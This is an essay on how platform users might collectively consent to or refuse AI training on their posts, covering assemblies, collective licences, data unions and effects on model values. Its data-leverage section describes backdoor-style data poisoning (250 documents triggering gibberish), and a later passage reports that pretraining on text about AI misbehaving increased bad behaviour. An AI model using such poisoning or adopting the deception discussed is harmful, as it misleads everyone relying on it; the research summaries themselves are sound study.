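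Kyi and colleagues invented this story, including its ending, to design an institution, so the refusal is not evidence of what real Instagram users would decide. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies did check that the procedure was realistic.

Parts of the design would be awkward in practice. Citizens' assemblies normally exclude anyone with a personal or professional interest in the matter, which keeps lobbyists out. On Instagram, applying that rule strictly would also exclude the illustrator, who has more at stake than almost anyone. The 75% threshold is also a problem, because if 60% of members accept the start-up's offer, the assembly makes no recommendation and somebody still has to decide what happens to the pictures. Since the platforms are asking for permission, a failed vote should presumably count as a no, but a platform might argue that nobody had forbidden the sale.

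An assembly's approval would also not count as consent under the GDPR, which requires each person's own agreement. Kyi and colleagues suggest that assemblies could instead set defaults that individuals can change. It would be much better for an assembly to choose the default than for the platform to choose it, as Shoptet does for its shopkeepers, but it would be just as unclear whether people who left the default unchanged agreed with it.

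### What real assemblies have achieved

In 2016 and 2017, 99 Irish citizens and a chairwoman spent five weekends discussing their country's near-total ban on abortion. In the final ballot, 64% of members favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reason. A year later, 66% of referendum voters chose to remove the ban from the constitution. The two votes were on different questions, but the result suggests that a small random group can anticipate a whole country fairly well. But the assembly only gave advice, and every Irish voter had a say afterwards.

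France's Citizens' Convention on Climate had 150 members, who met for seven long weekends in 2019 and 2020. Its budget was about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. When the members graded the government's response in 2021, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. A platform could treat an inconvenient refusal from its users the same way unless a law or contract obliged it to comply.

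Assemblies usually reach agreement. Kyi and colleagues cite research by Lage and others in which three-quarters of proposed policies had support from more than 90% of members. But members often write and revise their proposals together, so they may drop unpopular ideas before the final vote. Members might agree less on whether to sell every user's pictures.

Meta has shown that a platform can convene its users on a larger scale. In December 2022, Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta chose the subject and kept the final decision, so this was closer to consultation than consent.

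### Collective licences

Musicians have given permission collectively for more than a century, because no café owner could write to every composer whose songs the band might play. A body representing many rightsholders negotiates a collective licence that covers their work. The main versions differ in how they treat rightsholders who never joined that body.

| Type of licence | Whose work it covers | What someone who objects can do |
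|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Members who join | Stay out |
| Extended | Members and non-members | Opt out |
| Compulsory | Everyone | Claim payment, but not refuse |

A voluntary licence is closest to individual consent. According to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, UK organisations representing publishers and authors have developed one for generative AI and invited publishers to opt in. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between larger developers and larger publishers, and that many creators can't yet reach this market.

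But the licence covers only people who have heard of it and joined. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) notes that small and independent creators often lack the time or knowledge to join, so the catalogue stays incomplete and developers can't rely on it. People who write forum comments have even less reason to join, since a comment would earn them too little to justify filling in the form.

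#### Extended licences in Norway and Spain

An extended licence also covers rightsholders who aren't members of the collecting society that negotiated it. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) sets out the terms of one for AI training, which this Norwegian collecting society signed with the National Library of Norway on behalf of 23 organisations of authors, publishers, journalists and others. The library pays 45 million kroner for 2026, between $4 million and $5 million, to train Norwegian language models on text from the press. The licence will cover rightsholders whom Kopinor doesn't represent only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as representative.

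The agreement compares well with Reddit's deal with Google. Anyone can read it, it limits what the National Library of Norway may do, and it excludes photographs and specialised models that could deliver news. The library says it shares its models under a version of a common open-source licence with added restrictions on use. Rightsholders can exclude their work from future training, and every three months they can list articles to be removed from the training set, for instance because an article defames someone.

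Even so, nobody has to ask each journalist, and ending the agreement would not affect models that the library has already trained and shared. But the library agreed on the assumption that the texts left after people opt out would still be representative in volume, language, genre and period. If too many people opt out, the library can renegotiate or end the agreement, so Norwegian writers together have some power to stop the project.

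Spain's government proposed a broader scheme in late 2024 but had to abandon it. Its draft decree would have let an approved collecting society license works for training general-purpose AI, including works by non-members who didn't opt out. The government expected many rightsholders to refuse text and data mining under European copyright law, which it saw as an obstacle to AI development, but it assumed that many of them would agree if they were paid. Wolters Kluwer's *A first look at the Spanish proposal to introduce ECL* points out that the licence would have covered works even if their owners had already opted out of mining, so those owners would have had to opt out again.

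Illustrators, translators, stage directors and trade unions joined a campaign called "Not like this". *Interruption of adoption of draft royal decree* (Bustamante, 2025) reports that they feared the decree would let technology companies legalise past copying, and that most of the audiovisual sector thought the opt-out was inadequate. The minister of culture suspended the decree on 29 January 2025, and the International Publishers Association's *Madrid withdraws the royal decree on AI licenses* describes it as withdrawn. In October 2026, Qué!'s *La regulación de la IA generativa se atasca en el Gobierno* reported that regulation was still stuck.

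A defender of extended licences can reply that authors who don't opt out are better off under these licences than under the mining exception. Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI in December 2025, for internal uses such as AI tools in schools and workplaces. Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that Danish authors who don't opt out of the mining exception get nothing, while those who don't opt out of the extended licence are entitled to a share of the fees. This is a good reason to prefer extended licences to unpaid copying, but it doesn't help authors who don't want to take part at any price.

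Extended licences would be hard to apply to forum posts because European law allows them only where the collecting society sufficiently represents the people whose work it licenses. Norwegian journalists have had a union for generations, but people who give advice about infant sleep on Reddit have nothing comparable, so someone would have to build an organisation before the law could extend its decisions to others. Bergstrøm's *The present, past and future role of Extended Collective Licenses* lists representative organisations, public money and a culture that supports managing rights collectively among the conditions that such licences have depended on.

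#### India's compulsory licence

In December 2025, a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed to remove copyright holders' right to refuse AI training. Under DPIIT's *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. In return, they would pay a percentage of revenue from their AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would pay members and non-members who registered their works.

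Neither side had asked for a compulsory licence. Most of the technology companies consulted wanted permission to train for free, and the content industry unanimously wanted voluntary licences. The committee rejected an opt-out mainly because it would favour large companies, while small creators would often not know about it, couldn't negotiate and couldn't check whether developers obeyed it. This is a strong criticism of opt-outs, and it applies even more to ordinary users. But a compulsory licence solves the problem by letting no one refuse, including creators who could have used an opt-out.

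Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented and asked for an opt-out. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy institute, also preferred an opt-out, arguing that the plan could stall innovation and fail the creators it was meant to protect. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the Delhi High Court has held that developing language models would become economically unviable if training required licences from multiple sources. A single national licence would at least avoid the need for multiple licences. The committee promised a second paper by February 2026, but in October Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that it had not appeared.

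For the parent who wrote the sleep comment, India's plan would replace an unpaid licence with one that pays perhaps a fraction of a cent, and only if the parent registers the comment. Mandatory collective management is a milder version. Authors still couldn't decide individually, but the collecting society that represents them could refuse a developer, which it can't do under India's plan.

### A collective of platforms

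Reddit has already joined the RSL Collective, a non-profit that bargains collectively with AI developers. The collective launched on 10 September 2025 together with Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets websites state in machine-readable form what crawlers may do and what they must pay. RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) names Reddit, Quora, Medium and Yahoo among the first supporters. Digiday's *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL’s AI content* reports that the number of partners later passed 50 and that they can still make their own deals.

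Engadget's *Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and more are adopting a new licensing standard* reports that the RSL Collective sees itself as an equivalent of ASCAP and BMI, which collect royalties for American musicians. The comparison fits a newspaper that owns its articles much better than it fits Reddit. Songwriters are members of ASCAP and elect half of its board, whereas the parent isn't a member of the RSL Collective and only Reddit represents them there. Collective bargaining by platforms may raise the price of user content, but it adds a second intermediary without giving users a vote.

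### Data unions, cooperatives and trusts

Users could instead form a data union, which would bargain over its members' data as a trade union bargains over wages. The economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues called for such unions in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), arguing that one person has no bargaining power against a large technology company.

In April 2024, an American start-up called Vana launched a scheme for Reddit users to download their own posts and votes, pool them, and vote on whether to license the collection to AI developers. Users were free to do this because Reddit's licence to their content was non-exclusive. Vana said that about 141,000 people joined but only 21,000 uploaded their full data. Reddit banned Vana's forum for the project and accused the company of exploiting its data export system. Even if the scheme had succeeded, it would have had a weak bargaining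 position, because it could sell members' old posts but couldn't stop Reddit from selling them too.

Data cooperatives belong to their members. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, stores health data, and each person decides which research projects may use theirs. Members vote on how the organisation works, but they can't outvote a patient about the patient's own records, which protects dissenters very well. Running a cooperative like this takes staff, secure computers and members who care enough to attend meetings, so it seems more feasible for medical records than for forum posts.

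A data trust requires less of people. In *Bottom-up Data Trusts* (2019), Sylvie Delacroix and Neil Lawrence proposed that trustees manage people's data rights under a legal duty of undivided loyalty. There would be many trusts with different aims, and people could move between them. One trust might license posts only to universities, another might license them to the highest bidder, and a third might refuse all training. However, data trusts have mostly remained pilots. Trustees would also face the same problem as a union, because Reddit users can't hand over a power to refuse that the site's irrevocable licence has already removed.

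### Te Hiku Media's licence

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, avoided this problem by never granting the kind of licence that platforms use. It had decades of recordings in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018, it asked Māori speakers to read sentences aloud. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded some 310 hours of speech, enough to train a useful speech recognition model.

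The speakers gave their recordings to an organisation they knew, for a purpose they understood. Te Hiku Media looks after the recordings but doesn't claim to own the data. Under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori idea of guardianship, it shares them only for projects that respect Māori values and benefit Māori people. It chose this over an open licence because large companies have far more money and equipment to exploit open data than most Māori communities. It also turned down a company that wanted to buy recordings of the language.

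The Māori approach is the most convincing working example of collective consent to AI training, but it would be hard to copy on Reddit. Māori communities have their own institutions and a shared interest in a language that colonial schools once punished children for speaking. Reddit's users have little in common beyond using the same site. A small forum for parents of children with one rare disease might come close to the conditions Māori communities have, but a forum with 20 million members probably wouldn't.

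The licence also protects only what Te Hiku Media holds. The guardians of the recordings had no say when OpenAI trained its speech recognition model, Whisper, on more than 1,300 hours of Māori audio collected from the web, over four times as much as the 2018 campaign produced.

### How many people must withhold their data

Even without legal control over their old posts, users can refuse to write new ones. Nicholas Vincent and colleagues examined this kind of power in *Data Leverage* (2021). Users can withhold or delete data (a "data strike"), deliberately supply misleading data, or give their data to a competitor.

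How many people a strike needs depends on what the model is for. General-purpose language models are hard to weaken by withholding data. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls very slowly as training data grows. When data is what limits the model, their formula implies that removing a random fraction *f* of it multiplies the loss by 1/(1 − *f*)^0.095. Losing half the data raises the loss by about 7%, and losing 10% raises it by about 1%, so a random tenth of the internet's writers could go on strike and hardly affect the model.

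Dongyang Fan and colleagues tested something similar in 2025 by training fairly small models with and without text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Respecting the opt-outs made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but leaving out the major publishers made them noticeably worse at biomedicine. A strike is therefore strongest when its members hold most of the text on a subject. The few thousand programmers who understand an obscure database may have more power over a developer than millions of people who post about films.

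It can take fewer users to help a competitor than to hurt a company by withholding data. In simulations with recommendation systems, Vincent and Brent Hecht (2021) found that in some cases, if 20% of users gave their data to a small competitor, it could get 80% of the way to the original company's best performance. Additional data helps a company less when it already has a lot, so a small competitor can gain more from the same data than a large company loses without it. The simulations didn't test chatbots or account for the difficulty of persuading 20% of users to take part.

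Very few people are needed to influence a model with misleading data. Moritz Hardt and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) that a tiny share of freelancers could influence a CV-classifying model by all editing their CVs in the same way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 poisoned documents could make a language model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and that larger models needed no more than smaller ones. But this is sabotage rather than refusal, because it harms everyone who relies on the model. On Stack Overflow, it would also mislead readers who came for help.

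The strike by Stack Exchange's moderators suggests that bargaining power doesn't depend only on how many people take part. The moderators got the company to negotiate by withholding work that it needed every day. Reddit's buyers pay for access to new posts as well as old ones, so a strike by the people who write the most useful new posts could reduce what Reddit has to sell, though they would first have to find each other, probably on Reddit.

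### Outvoted users

Suppose 90% of an assembly votes to license Instagram pictures for training, and the illustrator is among those outvoted. The other users can permit the use of their own pictures, but it isn't obvious how their votes could permit the use of hers.

An American judge faced much the same problem with Google Books. Authors and publishers had sued Google for scanning library books, and their representatives agreed to a settlement that would have let Google sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners opted out. About 6,800 opted out. Judge Denny Chin rejected the settlement in 2011, partly because he thought copyright owners shouldn't have to come forward to keep rights they already had. He suggested that making it opt-in would resolve many of the objections. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 takes a similar view of data cooperatives. It encourages them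 but says in its preamble that people can't waive their rights under the GDPR.

Kyi and colleagues reply by letting individuals opt out of the assembly's decision. This helps the illustrator, who follows the news about AI, more than the parent, who left Reddit in 2017. It also weakens an assembly that votes no, because if each illustrator can still sell separately, the start-up can approach them one by one, as the company did with Ana and Bea. To bargain for everyone, an assembly has to bind the people who would say yes as well as those who would say no.

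In the United States, a trade union that wins a majority negotiates for everyone in the workplace, and its agreements bind even those who voted against it. A union can abuse this power. In *Steele v. Louisville & Nashville Railroad* (1944), a union with the sole right to bargain for railway firemen had barred Black workers from membership, then negotiated an agreement to push them out of their jobs. The Supreme Court let the union keep its power but required it to represent everyone fairly, including people it refused to admit.

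The union comparison suggests a sensible division in which an assembly settles matters that have to be the same for everyone, such as the price, the permitted uses and whether the platform sells anything at all. Each person can keep a veto over whether their own pictures go into the training set, since that doesn't have to be the same for everyone. A parliament can go further and change the limits for everybody, because copyright is partly its own creation. If it did, developers would rely on the law, and neither the assembly nor the platform would need to consent for anyone.

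Kyi and colleagues also recommend separate assemblies for vulnerable groups, but these protect minorities only where their data is separate from other people's. If the general assembly votes to allow training and the women's assembly votes against it, the platform needs a rule for photographs that show men and women together. The safer rule is to exclude these photographs unless both assemblies agree.

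### Who belongs, and who speaks for them

Before anyone can draw 150 members by lot, someone has to decide who is eligible. Stack Overflow has far more readers than writers, so if every visitor counts equally, people who have never answered a question could license the work of those who have. Restricting the draw to writers would deny a say to readers, even though the deal may change a site they depend on, and to people mentioned in posts.

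Including everyone the decision affects sounds fair, but the principle is hard to limit. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken seriously, it would give virtually everyone in the world a vote on virtually everything. Who is affected also depends on what the group decides, so nobody can know exactly who belongs in it until it has decided. A workable answer is to give different groups different powers. Authors could decide whether to license their posts, while readers and people shown in pictures could take part in the discussion and have a right to demand the removal of material about them.

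The platform will want to influence the group, whoever is in it. Members of an assembly serve only once, which makes them poor targets for lobbyists. Kyi and colleagues cite research suggesting that members can recognize slanted framing when they work together. The staff who choose the experts and write the briefing papers are easier to influence, especially if the company that wants the data pays them. Kyi and colleagues would give that job to a regulator or a neutral non-profit. The company could still pay, but through a fee that doesn't depend on the group's decision.

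Permanent representatives are more exposed to conflicts of interest. In Spain, the decree's only backer was SGAE, a society of authors and publishers that collects royalties and might have issued the new licences. An international federation of collecting societies had temporarily expelled SGAE in 2019, after a scandal in which some members earned large royalties from music broadcast on television in the middle of the night. The illustrators and translators who opposed the decree had good reason to question who would decide for them.

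### 100 million users or 150

Asking 100 million users for one minute each would take about 1.7 million hours, and hardly any of them would learn much. If 150 people met for 21 days, as the French convention did, and worked seven hours a day, they would use about 22,000 hours. Each member would have 147 hours to study the contract, question the buyer and hear from people who disagree. That is enough time to discover, for example, that a promise to respect deletions doesn't cover models that have already been trained.

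The assembly would not be cheap, but a platform of that size could afford it. The French convention's budget comes to about five cents per user for 100 million users, and is roughly a tenth of what Google reportedly pays Reddit each year. A pop-up costs less, but the platform would also have to keep track of 100 million answers and remove the posts of users who refuse from the data it sells.

The assembly can't show what any particular person wants. A random draw of 150 people has about a 22% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of users. Organisers can reserve seats for groups they know about, such as professional illustrators, but not for people whose reasons nobody has thought of. Asking every user finds those people, provided they notice the question.

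An assembly is therefore better than individual answers at working out what a fair deal would be, but worse at showing who wants to be part of it. A platform could use both by having the assembly negotiate the terms and then letting each user choose whether to accept them. It would still need a default for people who never answer. Former members like the parent would hear about neither the assembly nor the pop-up, so the best the assembly could do for them would be to leave their old posts out.

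## How the way of deciding changes whose values a model learns

If Reddit left out the old posts of everyone who never answered, future training sets would lose the sleep comment and most of what other former members wrote. A larger share of the text would come from people who still use the site. Every way of deciding about consent changes whose writing a model learns from, so it may also change the values the model expresses, for example when someone asks it about immigration or how strict to be with a child.

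The way consent is decided can change whose values a model learns only if it changes whose posts are in the training data and that change affects the model's answers. There is good evidence that both happen, but the values a model expresses only loosely match those of the people whose posts it learned from.

### Who writes the posts, and who ranks them

Even before anyone refuses, the posts that platforms license come from an unusual group of people. Rowe and colleagues noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 90% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 developer survey were men. The people who write most of the posts may be more unusual still, and people who only read add nothing to the archive. The Pew Research Center found in 2021 that the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults.

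Votes give some posts more influence than others. In 2019, OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least three. Reddit's voters therefore helped choose among pages that other people had written. A year later, an expanded version of this collection made up about 4% of the text available for training GPT-3, but 22% of the text used in training.

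Votes can also serve directly as preference data. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments and treats the higher-scoring one as better if it is also the newer one, so that a head start can't explain its score. But a high score doesn't always mean that many people independently liked a comment. In a 2013 experiment on a news-sharing site, Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments one extra upvote as soon as they appeared, which raised their final scores by 25% on average.

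Moderators decide what people can vote on. Suppose one parenting forum removes any advice to let babies cry and another recommends it. A developer that trained a model only on the first forum would get a one-sided picture of what parents think, even if many parents posted there.

### How refusals change the mix

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains whose text was used in three public training sets. Sites that mainly host user content supplied roughly 28% to 40% of the text, though the margins of error are wide. On the largest sites, the share of news text that robots.txt files put off limits to at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers rose from 3% to nearly 45% in the year to April 2024. Refusals also increased on forums and social media sites. A developer that respected these refusals would get less news and conversation, and relatively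 more text from shops and organisations describing themselves.

These figures are out of date, and defaults can shift the mix in other directions. In Czechia, Shoptet's default has since opted thousands of shops out.

Refusals may also change how reliable the training text is. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file in May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites had done so.

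The gap is much smaller for sites that refuse to send their pages to a crawler. About a quarter of each group blocked Anthropic's ClaudeBot in this way. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues didn't examine any training sets or models, so their results don't show that chatbots have learned more falsehoods. A developer can restore a balanced mix by filtering out unreliable sites and buying licences from reputable ones, but only if it has the money. Google can pay for Reddit's posts and a newspaper's archive, while a university probably can't.

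The same refusals can also affect some developers more than others. On the largest sites in one of the training sets, Longpre and colleagues found that robots.txt fully barred OpenAI's crawlers from 25.9% of the text but Meta's from only 4.1%. They suspect that many site owners didn't know about the less famous crawlers. A forum that meant to refuse all AI training might therefore be missing from one company's training data but present in another's.

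It is harder to predict which individual users would refuse. Lawenda expects people and organisations with more resources to find it easier to opt out, but cites research suggesting that whether people protect themselves online depends less on skill than on attitudes such as cynicism about privacy. If so, an opt-out would tend to exclude people who distrust technology companies, and the model would be trained on less of their writing about other subjects too.

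### Two groups and three rules

Suppose hobbyists write 80% of the posts on an art forum and professional illustrators write the other 20%. The illustrators follow AI news closely, so they are more likely to act on any choice the forum gives them, whether that means refusing or agreeing. Under an opt-out rule, 10% of hobbyists and 50% of illustrators refuse. Under an opt-in rule, 2% of hobbyists and 8% of illustrators agree. In each group, the people who act write about as much as those who don't.

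| Rule | Posts from A | Posts from B | B's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The platform decides | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Opt-out | 72 | 10 | 12% |
| Opt-in | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |

The opt-out rule cuts the illustrators' share almost in half because they opted out more. The opt-in rule makes the groups equal but leaves only about one thirtieth of the posts.

The 50% figure is also misleading if the forum is a small part of the training text. Suppose the forum's full archive would make up 5% of that text, and the illustrators write nothing elsewhere. Their posts are then 1% of the training text when the platform decides, about 0.5% under the opt-out rule, and about 0.08% under the opt-in rule. The opt-in rule gives illustrators an equal share of the forum's text but almost removes them from the training text as a whole. Their equal share would matter much more if a developer used the forum on its own,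 for instance as a source of preference data.

A developer could correct for the refusals by giving some posts more weight. Under the opt-out rule, counting each of B's remaining posts 1.8 times would bring the illustrators back to 20%. But those posts come from the half who didn't refuse, who may think quite differently about AI from the half who did. If an illustrator opted out because she believes image models exploit artists, colleagues who don't object would represent her profession. The developer would also have to know which users are illustrators, and many forums don't collect that information.

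### Whether the mix changes the model's answers

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine language models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion surveys with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only on internet text came closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models that had also learned from human feedback came closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. This profile resembled that of the workers OpenAI had described hiring to give feedback, almost none of whom were over 65. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly.

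These results fit the idea that contributors pass on their values, but they show only that certain models, now old, resembled certain groups. People who write a lot online are often highly educated, yet the models trained only on internet text didn't match highly educated people best, so the people who contribute most may not be the ones a model most resembles.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training datasets behind three families of open models and found between 1.7 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the text correlated strongly with those in the models' answers, at 0.88 on average. Most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training. But all the datasets leaned the same way on each issue, so the comparison can't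 show that different text would have produced a different model.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the training text affects a model's answers. They gave each version of an open model extra pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or random web pages. Each version then went through ordinary post-training in English. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction. However, the model had seen little Chinese before, so 6,400 English posts on a popular subject would probably change the model's answers much less.

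Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing the art forum example in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answered differently. They then trained models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the majority, so when a group supplied 80% of the training answers, more than 80% of the model's answers matched that group's. On other questions, changing a group's share mattered mainly between 30% and 70%, and had little further effect outside that range.

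If forum posts worked like survey answers, the opt-out rule would barely change the model's answers to new questions, because the hobbyists already dominate at 80%. An even split would change them a lot. But most posts on an art forum are about brushes and deadlines, so a model has to pick up any values from them indirectly. The exaggeration also largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

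A model can even learn from people without learning their values. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on varying amounts of text about AI systems. Extra documents about AI behaving badly made the models behave worse, while extra documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. These documents were synthetic, but what people write online could have a similar effect. Someone who warns on Reddit that AI systems might deceive us presumably opposes deception, yet the warning could make a model slightly more likely to deceive.

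### Whether post-training matters more

A sceptic could say that attention to forum posts is misplaced, because developers decide a model's values later, in post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) offers strong support for this view. The researchers asked models about subjects such as immigration at many points during post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed the models' stances quickly. Training one small model on real conversations with ChatGPT raised its probability of answering neutrally about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training the same model on a set of machine-written examples instead made it more supportive of immigration. The neutrality in the first case probably came from ChatGPT's cautious replies rather than from the people talking to it.

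Later training on preferences usually changed the model's values little, because the better and worse answers in standard datasets express almost the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers with clearly different values, this training changed the model's values much more. A fairly small set of examples chosen by a developer can therefore affect a model's values more than a huge archive licensed by a platform.

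But post-training starts from a model that pretraining has already shaped. Developers often represent people's preferences with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data but started from different language models. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love". Those built on Meta's Llama gave relatively more weight to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom".

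About 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap between the Gemma and Llama versions, but not the gap between either of them and versions built on Qwen, a Chinese model. Christian and colleagues found the same differences in the language models before any post-training, but couldn't trace those differences to particular texts. The effects Tice and colleagues found also weakened in post-training but didn't disappear.

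A developer can often correct a model's leaning, but only if the developer notices it and thinks it worth correcting. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set of answers removed a model's preference for one party, however strong that preference was. Other common methods left some of it in place.

Preferences can also pass from one model to another in ways that no user could refuse. Liu and colleagues used models with a known preference to answer maths and general knowledge questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up some of the preference, although the training text contained no explicit questions of opinion. If the illustrator opts out of a company's next model, her old posts could still faintly influence it through answers written by the previous model.

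The sceptic is probably right that post-training has more effect than pretraining on how a model answers questions its developer has thought about. A user who worries about a model's values therefore has more reason to ask what happens to a forum's votes, which can be used in post-training, than what happens to any single post.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers with a written list of principles, and training rewards the answers that fit them better. A rule that appears in no Reddit post can therefore override values the model learned from millions of them. For people who care about a model's values, helping to decide the rules may matter more than being able to refuse the use of their own posts.

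In 2023, Anthropic tried giving the public a say in a model's values through a project called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on each other's. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers kept statements that had support across the main opinion groups and trained a model on the result. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests such as maths.

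The participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and the organisers left such divisive statements out. That is a sensible way to write rules most people can accept, but it left Anthropic to settle the hardest questions itself. Anthropic was also free to ignore the results. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disabled people, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

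Researchers can also ask people to choose between answers rather than write rules. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 233,000 such choices by 3,603 people in the United States, Italy, France, Brazil and India, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing the sample wasn't enough when models produced the answers in the usual way, because the answers were so alike that people had little chance to express less common values. Training on those choices hardly changed the model. Models trained on choices between deliberately varied answers better reflected the intended values in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons, up from about half.

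How researchers combine people's answers can matter more than whom they ask. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on subjects related to gender. Models trained on ratings from different groups, such as liberals and conservatives, differed by 3 to 5 percentage points on measures of toxicity and emotional awareness. The method of combining ratings had a larger effect, since keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using only the majority's. Minority opinions can therefore be lost when a developer combines the ratings, even if the group of raters is balanced.

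Ali and colleagues paid their participants and told them their answers would help train future models. That is far better consent than Reddit has from the parent who wrote about infant sleep. A developer could therefore get most of its guidance on values from people who knowingly agreed to give it. If using the parent's comment requires permission, the developer would still need to get it.

### Whether any of the shares is fair

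When the art forum's platform decides, every post gets equal weight, which favours people who post a lot. The opt-out rule shrinks the illustrators' share because they used their right to refuse. The opt-in rule happens to give both groups equal shares, but the shares would be equal whether illustrators were half of the forum's members or a twentieth.

These three rules decide whose posts a developer may use. They aren't designed to represent anyone, and each group's share of the training data is a side effect. A developer that wants a representative model must choose whether to represent posts, users or the wider public, and then sample or weight people accordingly. It can do that under any of the rules, as long as enough people in each group have agreed.

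Matching the public isn't always a good aim either. Santurkar and colleagues point out that a model could match a group's racist views. They also found that one OpenAI model gave President Biden an approval rating above 99%, which made it more a caricature of liberals than a fair representation of them. A parent who asks a chatbot how to put a baby to sleep safely needs the right answer, even if it differs from the average opinion on Reddit.

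### Whether it is good to be learned from

For some people, having their writing in the training data is mostly a benefit. A model trained on thousands of posts by parents of children with a rare disease may give the next parent better advice. Speakers of a language with little text online gain even more, because a model may barely work in that language without their writing.

But a group can be well represented in the training data and still be harmed by the resulting model. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software for detecting hate speech was up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Black users had written many of the tweets the software learned from, but other people had decided which ones counted as offensive. For the illustrator on Instagram, better representation of her style could make the model a stronger competitor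 to her.

Refusing also has a downside, because other people's writing then makes up more of the training data. In Uyghur, a language spoken mainly in north-western China, state media supplies up to 17.8% of the web text available for training, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). If half of the other text disappeared, that share could rise to as much as about 30%. Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries and found that commercial chatbots describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The comparison is consistent with their experiment but doesn't prove that state media caused the difference. Uyghur speakers who keep their writing out of training sets may therefore give the Chinese government more influence over what chatbots say in Uyghur.

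That is a good reason for some Uyghur speakers to consent, but it doesn't entitle a platform to consent for them. A Uyghur writer in exile may fear that her posts could help a model recognise how dissidents talk, and may reasonably care more about that than about the chatbot's answers. If she agrees only because the model would otherwise repeat the government's views in her language, her consent is also less free than it looks. Developers could ease that pressure by limiting how much state media they train on, which they can do without her posts.
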